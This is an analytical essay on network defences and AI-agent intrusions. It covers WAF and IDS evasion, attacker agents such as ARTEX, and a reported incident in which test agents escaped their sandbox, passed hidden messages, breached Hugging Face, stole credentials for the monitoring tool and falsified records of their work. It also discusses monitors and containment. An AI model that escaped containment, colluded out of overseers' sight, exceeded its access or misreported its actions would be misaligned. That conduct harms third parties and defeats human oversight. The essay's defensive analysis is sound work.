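A rule that describes an attack accurately can still miss it if the software applying the rule misreads the traffic. Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham described this problem in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (1998). A message crosses the network in pieces, which both the monitor and the target computer have to reassemble. Programs differ in how they reassemble pieces that overlap or break the standard. An attacker can send a piece that the monitor accepts and the target discards, or the reverse, so that the monitor reads a harmless message while the target receives the attack.

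Ptacek and Newsham tested four commercial detection systems and got past all of them. The systems could not determine how each target would process an ambiguous piece of traffic. An intrusion prevention system (IPS) in the path of the traffic has an advantage because it can rewrite an ambiguous message into one clear form before passing it on.

The same problem has since appeared in website defences. A web application firewall inspects requests before they reach a site's own software, and both must interpret each request's format. In *WAFFLED* (2025), Seyed Ali Akhavani and colleagues altered harmless parts of requests until the firewall and the site's software interpreted them differently. They confirmed 1,207 ways past five widely used firewalls, including those of Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare. They also found that more than 90% of the websites they checked accepted two common formats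 for form data interchangeably, so an attacker can often choose the one the firewall handles worse.

Adding more rules does not help in these cases, because the rules are never applied to the malicious text. Akhavani and colleagues instead built a program that checks each request against the official standard, then rewrites or rejects any that don't conform. It stopped all the bypasses they had found. An attacker who gets past the firewall still needs a flaw worth exploiting in the website behind it.

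### Setting off the rule on purpose

If a company with 2,000 employees locks an account for ten minutes after five wrong passwords, an attacker can keep one employee locked out all day with 720 wrong passwords, and every employee locked out with about 17 a second. At its peak rate, Storm-0940 could have locked 5,800 accounts under this rule.

In 2017, IBM's researchers reported that the QakBot malware had locked hundreds to thousands of employees at some companies out of their accounts, which kept them from working. The lockouts were probably a side effect of the malware guessing passwords to spread through the network. Microsoft's cloud login now counts wrong passwords separately for familiar and unfamiliar locations, so wrong guesses from another country don't normally lock out the owner at home.

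An attacker can also deliberately turn the defence against a chosen victim. In 2007, the security researcher Daniel Cid showed that an outsider could trick Fail2ban and similar programs by getting text into the server's log. The programs read the text as a failed login from whatever address the outsider had named and banned that address, which could have been the administrator's own. The developers corrected how the programs read the logs, but the weakness can return whenever a trigger relies on something the attacker writes.

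Someone who sends a single packet and needs no reply can put any return address on it. If a rule blocks the sender of every suspicious packet, an outsider can use this to make a company block its own email provider. The address used in a completed TCP connection is much harder to fake, because completing the connection requires receiving the replies. Before approving an automatic block, a company should check whether an outsider could make someone else appear responsible.

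### An intrusion by an AI agent

In *AI agent at the wheel*, Clark (2026), who directs threat research at the cloud security company Sysdig, describes an intrusion that the company recorded on 10 May 2026. The intruder entered an internet-facing server through a known flaw in marimo, a program for writing and running Python code. The intruder took two sets of Amazon cloud credentials from the server and used them about an hour later to fetch an SSH key from the victim's secrets storage service. The intruder then opened eight short sessions on a gateway server, and in under two minutes had copied an entire internal database.

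Clark says the whole attack took less than an hour, though his own timeline runs to about 69 minutes. The intruder held the stolen credentials for an hour before using them, then finished the theft in six minutes. A rule that revoked the credentials when something read them on the first server would have had an hour to work, but an analyst who started from the first suspicious request to Amazon's cloud had almost no chance of stopping the theft.

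Without guessing any passwords, an attacker can get around a rule that counts requests from each address. The 12 requests for stored secrets came from 11 addresses within 22 seconds, so no address sent more than two. But they all used stolen credentials, and a limit on how many addresses may use one credential in a minute could have caught them.

Clark gives several reasons for thinking that a language model was choosing the commands. One block of commands opened with a note in Chinese that means "See what else we can do". The commands put markers between their results, which help a program read them but are of little use to a person. The intruder also copied a table named "credential" from a database that nothing on the gateway identified. The table doesn't exist in the product whose layout the intruder seemed to assume, so the name looks like a guess. Clark concedes that a good human script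 could show any one of the formatting habits but argues that the combination is conclusive. The inference is reasonable, but Sysdig did not have the attacker's own records.

In Clark's account, no defence blocked the intruder. The case therefore shows an agent improvising in an unfamiliar network, but not what it would have done if a rule had stopped it. Sysdig recorded a second intrusion of this kind on 29 May, through the same flaw.

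Clark expects rules that match a known attacker's commands to become less useful quickly, because an agent writes new commands for each target. He thinks rules that detect what the attacker is trying to do, such as reading credentials or copying a database, will last longer. Sysdig sells that kind of detection, but the argument fits his case, because the intruder had to read the database to copy it, however the commands were worded.

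### What agents do when something stops them

Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, had the records that Sysdig lacked, because an attacker's agent accidentally put them on a public web server. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes a session from May in which an operator sent one instruction and the Chinese model DeepSeek did the rest. DeepSeek ran inside Hermes Agent, the framework that Rehman and colleagues compared with their rule-writing system.

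The agent first chose a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 Langflow systems, one of which ran a version it could attack, but that system lacked a setting the attack needed. The agent gave up on Langflow, looked into ten other product families, and chose n8n, which automates office workflows. It probed about 40 n8n systems, and three ran vulnerable versions. One of these had web forms the attack could have used, but the forms all required a login. The agent tried more than 50 further targets, found no usable form, and compromised none of them.

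The agent adapted by looking for an easier victim. It never got past the login. This protects a company if the attacker will take any victim, but is less reassuring if the attacker has singled that company out. The same operator attacked more than 460 targets by automated and manual means, and Unit 42 could confirm only three successes. In IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*, Andy Piazza, a director at Unit 42, says most of the AI attacks they see "are not very successful".

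By the autumn, the attackers had better tools, such as ARTEX, a free framework in which several AI agents carry out a penetration test (an attack that a company orders on its own network to find weaknesses). Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used it in real attacks, including Storm-0940. Most attempts in the Storm-0940 campaign failed, but *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that the group gained lasting privileged access at many organisations, in several cases in under three hours.

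Google's investigators saw ARTEX rewrite its scripts after each failure and try to run them another way during an attack on a Linux business system, according to ITmedia's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡*, a Japanese account of Google's and the FBI's findings. Despite the rewriting, security software on the victims' computers blocked some attempts to move to other machines, and some cloud operations failed because the stolen account lacked permission.

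An intrusion that Unit 42 described in September followed the same pattern. According to ITmedia's *2週間の侵入作業を10時間未満に圧縮 AIエージェント“フル活用”の攻撃の全貌*, a human attacker with AI agents did in under ten hours what would normally take about two weeks. The agents gathered passwords from the company's source code and obtained full administrator rights. They also tried to hide a backdoor in the files the company uses to build its cloud systems, but a fixed rule stopped them by strictly limiting who could change the main copy of those files.

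The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen incidents of this kind since September 2026, and some disrupted victims' work. The title of its advice, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), sums up its view. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists the usual openings as default or leaked passwords, weakly protected programming interfaces and configuration mistakes. Fixed rules already cover most of these, where somebody has applied them.

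### What gave the agents away

The agents left many traces. When ARTEX checked what a stolen Amazon account was allowed to do, it produced 27 log entries in 23 seconds. In the attack on the Linux system, it left 240 entries, including errors that suggest several of its agents were overwriting each other's work. Unit 42 lists similar signs, such as many simultaneous logins and rapid switching between refused and accepted requests. The tools also leave files with recognisable names.

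The file names will help only until somebody changes them. Speed is a better trigger, because an attacker has to slow down to avoid it, which gives defenders back some of the time the agent had taken from them. But an agent loses little by waiting, because it can work slowly on a thousand companies at once, whereas a person who works slowly on one company loses a week.

Google expects the attackers to become quieter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* gives no measurements to support that forecast, but the attackers are plainly noisy now because they choose speed over stealth, and they can change that choice.

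How well decoys work depends less on the attacking agent's speed. The NCSC recommends them to give early warning and to use up an agent's time and limited number of attempts. The intruder in Clark's case copied a table because of its name, so a decoy table called "credential" would probably have worked on it. Agents that have read about decoys may learn to be more suspicious, but they would then have to hesitate over real passwords too.

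Unit 42 recommends responding with an automated playbook that simultaneously revokes credentials, ends sessions, halts the system that builds and releases software, and isolates the cloud account. Timing matters because if a playbook revoked the password first and ended the open sessions ten minutes later, an agent could use one of those sessions to create a new password.

### An attacker trained against the defender

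In *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration*, Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026) tested a defence against an attacker who practises on it, which field reports can't do. They ran the test in CAGE Challenge 4, a simulated company network that researchers use to compare automated defenders. They chose what they call the strongest published defender, a team of five programs trained by reinforcement learning. A fixed rule decides when each program stops investigating and starts repairing. If a program finds a malicious file on a computer, it restores the computer, which removes the attacker.

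Shaikh and colleagues' attacker combines a language model with a second program. The language model picks a goal and a target every 20 steps, or after a failed move. The second program picks each move from a list of ten, including scanning, exploiting a service and lying low. Only the second program was trained, using reinforcement learning, for at least 20,000 practice episodes before training could stop early. The researchers then ran 200 episodes of up to 500 steps each.

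| Attacker | Episodes with at least one computer compromised |
|---|---|
| Small general language model (Qwen3) with trained controller | 200 of 200 |
| Language model specialised in security, with trained controller | 188 |
| Best language model alone (QwQ-32B) | 60 |
| Trained controller alone | 0 |

Of the 14 language models that Shaikh and colleagues tried alone, eight never compromised anything. The controller without a language model learned to keep repeating one scanning move, because scanning earned it small rewards. The researchers acknowledge that they did not adjust the rewards to suit this controller, so its score of zero is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

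The paper repeatedly calls the defender adaptive but describes it as fixed in the experiment. The defender reacted to what it found and never learned from losing, while the attacker had thousands of episodes in which to learn the defender's habits. The result therefore agrees with the game theory in the previous section, where a predictable policy does badly against an opponent who has studied it. It does not show whether a defender trained against this attacker would have withstood its attacks.

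The measure of success also favours the attacker, because one compromised computer counts even if the defender restores it a few steps later. The paper doesn't report how much damage the attacker did compared with what an undefended network would have suffered. A defence that loses one laptop per attack and then recovers it might be acceptable.

A real intruder would be noticed long before attacking a company 20,000 times, but could buy the same security product and practise on it privately. That is a reason for the company to add local rules that an attacker can't rehearse against, such as decoys whose location only the company knows.

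The language models in the experiment were small, and the largest ones now available do far better. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards against misuse switched off, had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports the NCSC's caveat that this is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

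### Listing what is allowed

Most of the rules that failed in these cases list what is bad, such as a known file, a forbidden phrase or too many failures. Such a list goes out of date whenever an attacker invents something. A rule can instead list what is allowed and block the rest, as Suricata's firewall mode does. That list has to be updated when the organisation changes its own work, but those changes are less frequent and the organisation can know about them in advance.

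The rules that held up against the agents were mostly of this kind. The n8n forms admitted only people with a login, and the company in Unit 42's September case let only approved changes into its main files. Whoever set these rules didn't need to foresee DeepSeek or ARTEX. The NCSC similarly advises organisations to make as many services as possible reachable only by staff and partners.

An allow-list doesn't stop an attacker who uses something on it. ConnectWise's application, for example, was on its customers' lists. The remedy is to narrow the entry, such as by letting a backup application copy files but not assign administrator roles. Narrower entries take more work to write and are easier to get wrong.

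The list's main drawback is that it interrupts work. Suppose a company of 500 people needs 20 new entries a week, for new suppliers, programs and websites. If each takes an administrator half an hour and holds up an employee for two hours, the list uses 50 working hours a week, more than one full-time job. Administrators will be under pressure to approve requests without much checking, and few people will ask them to remove old entries, so after some years the list may permit nearly everything.

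Drawing up the first list of permitted traffic is also hard. A list that permits everything seen in a month of recorded traffic misses rare but legitimate work, and it also permits whatever an intruder who was already inside was doing. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the NCSC regards this as an open research problem. Its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, asks whether AI could analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route its clients use, or identify every network call a program could ever make. If AI could do this, people could approve a strict list with far less fear of blocking something legitimate.

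For now, the work of maintaining the list depends heavily on the machine. A database server that exchanges data with three other servers needs only three entries, which may not change for years. A lawyer's laptop needs a list that changes every week, with requests to add services such as Google Drive from the first day.

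## Are fixed responses enough against a rogue AI agent?

A rogue AI agent acts against the wishes of the people who run it. In the best-documented attack by such agents, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies concluded that defenders need more AI to keep up, while some other security specialists thought the attack called for the same precautions as before.

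### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent must exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from dangerous hacking, to measure their full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, a package server inside OpenAI's network.

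Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and the package server was one of the few things they could reach. They used it to leave each other messages, found flaws in it that let them reach the internet, and then searched Hugging Face for material about the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and OpenAI let its investigators work on the premises for six days.

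On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. The next day, an agent uploaded a dataset file designed to make Hugging Face's computers return their stored passwords and keys when they processed it. At 16:07 UTC, agents got one of those computers to run their commands. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator access in several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of servers that run as one system), and they then copied private source code. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July in its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seem to relate to the test.

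### What fired, and what people did

| Date | What fired | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many ports to find services it can reach | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after the agents' activity had brought down the package server | Staff took the server offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
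| 9 July | OpenAI's network controls refused an agent's attempt to reach the internet | The agent got out through the package server |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's alert-sorting software, which uses a language model, connected several signals and flagged an intrusion | Staff closed the flaws, revoked credentials and rebuilt the affected servers |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes later |

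Some kind of defence worked at almost every stage, but neither company describes a case in which software alone contained the agents. The refusal on 9 July resembles the law firm's firewall, which blocked one connection and left the intruder free to try another.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03, but staff did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. By 14:43, agents had stolen cloud credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They took control of an underlying server at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48, which staff deleted early the next morning.

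Hugging Face's delay is harder to measure because its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) doesn't give the time of the alert. The agents first ran commands there on Saturday. In the disclosure, published the following Thursday, the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so its staff probably responded on Monday, about a day after the agents got administrator access. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

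A pre-authorized response might have ended the incident on 27 June. OpenAI could have had a rule to pause any test whose agents scan the network outside their sandbox, and a mistaken pause would have delayed testing by a few hours. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

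However, the staff on duty that day knew about the scan and its source and saw no need to stop. Whoever wrote the rules might have thought the same way and exempted hacking tests, since scanning is normal for a program that is supposed to hack. The people who later led the response didn't yet understand that the agents were cooperating. A rule written in June would have had the same gap unless its author had instead assumed that anything outside the sandbox is a reason to stop.

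### The case for defending with agents

Most people who say defenders need AI agents sell AI, sell security software or run platforms that attackers target. They have an interest in the answer, but some also have first-hand experience. Hugging Face says it used AI agents to analyse the attackers' log and finished in hours what would usually take days.

Their best argument is that a rule's author can't foresee every attack. OpenAI says its agents exploited at least three previously unknown flaws in the same package server. They also combined flaws, passwords and permissions that looked harmless separately. One agent wrote a small web page into a very long web address, got an outside screenshot service to open it, and read stolen data out of the resulting picture. Nobody would have had a rule against that method. A defending agent could notice that a sandbox was requesting odd screenshots,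 work out why, and close the route before the next agent used it.

The attack supports part of this argument. AI sorted the alerts and read the logs, probably better than people would have. But according to Hugging Face, people chose the containment measures and carried them out. The case therefore supports using AI to trigger a response and to investigate, but it doesn't test an AI agent that chooses the response.

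Hugging Face first gave the logs to leading commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, because an analyst submitting attack code looks like an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own computers. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns against assuming that response tools will work on a real attacker's material. If containment had depended on one of the blocked models, the block would have come during the attack. A rule that isolates a server doesn't need to read the attacker's code. Hugging Face advises testing a model and having it ready before an attack.

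The incident also shows what a persistent agent may do when it can't finish its task. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, and that agents were more likely to join in the longer they had to work. An AI agent told to remove an intruder it can't remove would be in a similar position. It would also have the security team's permissions, and might disable accounts it was never supposed to touch. In OpenAI's later tests, however, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. A commercial defender would presumably have similar restraints, though a customer would want them tested on an intrusion that the agent can't stop.

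AI agents have broken into simulated networks, but the NCSC's caveat about the hardest of those tests means these results don't settle whether a defender needs an agent.

### When the attacker changes method faster than the rules

Suppose an attacker changes method every 10 minutes, and a company needs 4 hours to design, approve and deploy a new rule. The attacker can then try 24 methods between one update and the next. If each method has a 5% chance of getting past the existing rules, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the 24 works is

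1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%.

If the company cut its update time to one hour, the attacker could try only six methods per update, and the probability would be 26%. That looks like a strong argument for faster updates, and so for letting an AI agent write and install the rules without waiting for approval.

The argument depends on what the new rule covers, though. If each update blocks only the methods the attacker has already tried, the next method still has a 5% chance of working. The attacker tries 144 methods a day, so the probability that at least one works that day is above 99.9%, whether the company updates every four hours or every ten minutes. A quick update can still close a route that the attacker is already using, and it can cover methods nobody has tried yet if its author understands what the failed ones had in common.

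OpenAI went through a real update cycle of this kind. At 19:50 on 5 July, staff began investigating the package server. About five and a half hours later, at 01:16, a rebuilt server was running. Staff had removed the shared password that agents used, blocked the vulnerable paths, and restricted the requests that agents could make. Later that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the server failed. The tests resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July agents reached the internet through the server again. The fix had lasted less than 47 hours, and the tests were paused for much of that time.

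The agents also found another way to communicate. They had previously written messages into files on the server, and after the rebuild they put them in directory names. METR says this required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. Removing those permissions would have made the server useless to the agents. OpenAI had quickly and competently repaired the flaws it knew about, but agents that kept looking for a route to the outside could still reach a shared server that had one.

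Containment changes the calculation because it uses the attacker's failures. Suppose that on each attempt a tripwire has a probability *r* of locking the attacker out before the method can work, and that the method otherwise works with probability *q*. The chance that the attacker ever gets through is

*P* = (1 − *r*)*q* / (*r* + *q* − *rq*).

With *q* at 5%, the results are as follows.

| Chance that an attempt triggers containment (*r*) | Chance that the attacker ever gets through (*P*) |
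|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 80% | 1% |

Here the company never updates a rule during the attack. A trigger that catches only one attempt in five still leaves the attacker with just a 17% chance of success, because an attacker who improvises has to keep making attempts, and any of them may be caught and end the attack. This approach suits defence against AI agents, which have so far been noisy. It was therefore a mistake on 9 July to refuse the agent's connection but let the agent keep running. Stopping its run after the refusal would have ended its search for another route, although other agents had already found one.

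The formula assumes that containment is permanent and that attempts are independent, but neither holds in practice. An attacker who can come back ten times from new addresses raises the 5% in the table to about 39%. If hundreds of agents share what they learn, isolating one does little, so the response has to close the route or revoke the credential for all of them. A careful agent may also work out which attempts trigger the response. *r* can be high only if the trigger tolerates some false positives. OpenAI's agents often ran into broken tools and missing files for innocent reasons, so a rule that stopped a run after every refused connection would have stopped many honest runs.

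### Containment that works whatever the method

Cutting outbound connections stops an intruder from sending commands in and taking data out, regardless of how the intruder got in. OpenAI eventually did this on 20 July, when it blocked all outbound network access from the affected kind of sandbox. It then removed the package server from that environment.

An agent can get through a network boundary by using its exceptions. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they got out through a service that did. The company now forbids high-risk work from reaching the internet even indirectly and enforces this with two independent layers of network controls. In September 2026, another AI agent got past a network filter.

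At Hugging Face, a rule that cut the hijacked servers off from the outside world but let them reach the company's own website would have left the agents in control. A program on each server fetched the agents' instructions every five seconds from a public dataset on that site and uploaded the results to the same place. The servers processed public datasets, so they needed to read from the site, but they had much less reason to write to it. A rule against writing would have blocked the uploaded results. The agents would still have had their original method, which returned data through the page that shows visitors the first rows of a dataset.

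| Containment | Stops, whatever the method | What could get round it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut every outbound connection from the affected machines | Remote commands and the removal of data | A permitted service that passes traffic on, like OpenAI's package server | All work that needs outside data |
| Revoke every credential that the machines could read | Use of stolen credentials elsewhere | A stolen signing key, which lets the intruder make new credentials | Services fail until staff issue replacements |
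| Rebuild the machines from clean copies | Programs the intruder left behind | The original flaw, if nobody has closed it | An outage, and the loss of evidence unless staff copy the disks |
| Stop the agents | Everything they would have done next | Material left behind for later agents | Lost results |

On 19 July, agents in another test at OpenAI found signing key material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to give themselves administrator access. An automatic rule that replaced only the passwords would not have prevented this.

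Stopping the agents is the most reliable response on the list, but only the organisation that runs them can do it. METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. Hugging Face, the victim, had no way to end those runs.

The cost of cutting connections varies widely. Suppose a company of 500 people does half its normal work while offline and values an hour's work at $60. Cutting everybody off for four hours costs $60,000, so the company needs a fairly trustworthy trigger, especially since an attacker might set it off on purpose. Cutting off a database server that never needs to contact the outside costs almost nothing, so the company should block the server's outbound traffic permanently instead of waiting for a trigger. The more of its network a company can treat this way, the less it depends on detecting attacks.

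The SANS Internet Storm Center gives similar advice. It argues that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, not the techniques, and that defenders should still isolate whatever runs code, grant few permissions, use credentials that expire quickly, and watch for machine accounts that behave strangely. Elastic, which sells security software, says its existing rules already cover the kinds of behaviour seen at Hugging Face. Its post matches rules to an attack whose details were already public, which is much easier than catching an attack as it happens. The post therefore shows that such behaviour is detectable in principle, but not that the rules would have fired in time.

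### How much to leave to the agent

A company can choose a middle option between fixed rules alone and an unrestricted AI agent by granting authority according to the damage a mistake would do. OpenAI now does something like this with its own staff. Monitoring software reads the reasoning and actions of its AI agents and is supposed to notify people within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers.

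The important change is that staff must now pause a test unless they can show that the alert is false. On 27 June, the alert was correct, but staff judged that it didn't matter. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the test. The rule doesn't cover the monitor that raised the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, but if it had, the 30-minute limit would have expired at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, though it made that estimate when it already knew what to look for.

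An AI agent could take part in the same arrangement. It could investigate an alert, recommend a response and carry out easily reversible actions from a list that people had approved. The agent's flexibility would help most in shortening the investigation. The pause would remain the fixed default, so it would still happen if the agent reached no conclusion, refused the task or ran out of time, and the agent couldn't cancel it without evidence.

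The July attack suggests that letting such an agent read anything is risky. The 956 secrets at OpenAI were only read, but an agent with a password can do whatever the password allows. Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting an agent's knowledge to one specialised field, reducing the range of its actions, and letting it plan only over a short period. For a security agent, reducing the range of actions would mean restricting its commands and hiding the contents of stored passwords from it. Limiting it to short-term planning fits the job less well, because intruders can work over weeks.

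The defending agent also has to be out of the intruder's reach. On 19 July, the stolen secrets included credentials for the tool that had raised the alert. A fixed rule has the same weakness if the intruder can edit it, so whatever runs the responses needs its own accounts, with credentials that nothing else on the network can read.

### A guard that has no goals

Bengio and colleagues propose that a non-agentic AI such as the Scientist AI should guard against an agent's harmful actions, much as the Scaffold checks the Predictor's answers. A company could place such a guard between its defence agent and its security tools. If the agent proposed disabling 200 accounts, the guard would first estimate the chance of a serious outage. The guard could also advise the analysts directly, so that no AI with goals would be involved.

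Bengio argues that the guard must be at least as capable as the AI it checks. In the case of the agent that read data out of a screenshot, a weaker guard might rate the request to take a screenshot of a web page as harmless, because it would not work out what the page contained or who would read the image. If the agent can plan several steps further than the guard can follow, it can divide a harmful plan into steps that each look acceptable. A guard as capable as the best agents would need comparable resources, and somebody would have to build a new one whenever the agents improved.

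There are two ways to soften the requirement. The guard could refuse whatever it doesn't understand, which lets a less capable guard be safe but blocks more legitimate work. During an attack, blocking the defending agent's actions also lets the intruder carry on. The other way is to restrict what the agent can reach, which doesn't require understanding its plans. A network that permits no outside connections stops the screenshot trick even if nobody knows what it was for, provided the boundary is complete.

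In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI tested its review feature, which has another model check risky commands before they run, on recordings from the incident. The feature would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording. But those actions had already happened, and the agents weren't trying to get past the reviewer. The actions a reviewer misses are also not a random sample of the dangerous ones, and an agent trained or motivated to fool it might get more of them through.

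The agents in July wrongly believed that the software scoring the test would read the records of their work, so they looked for ways to falsify those records. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. Some agents had arranged for a different command to run from the one shown in the record. OpenAI says the attempts it observed didn't affect the logs its own monitors ultimately receive. A guard is therefore safer if it controls the command itself, at a point the agent can't alter, than if it relies on the agent's account of its actions.

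Even a perfect guard protects only against the agents it checks. In a 2023 reply to an early version of Bengio's proposal, Roman Leventov objected that building one safe system doesn't bind anyone who builds another. Likewise, a law firm can put a guard on its own AI agent but not on an intruder's. OpenAI says the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged the ExploitGym agents' work as dangerous, but it had turned them off for the test. Hugging Face had no part in that decision and had only its own defences.
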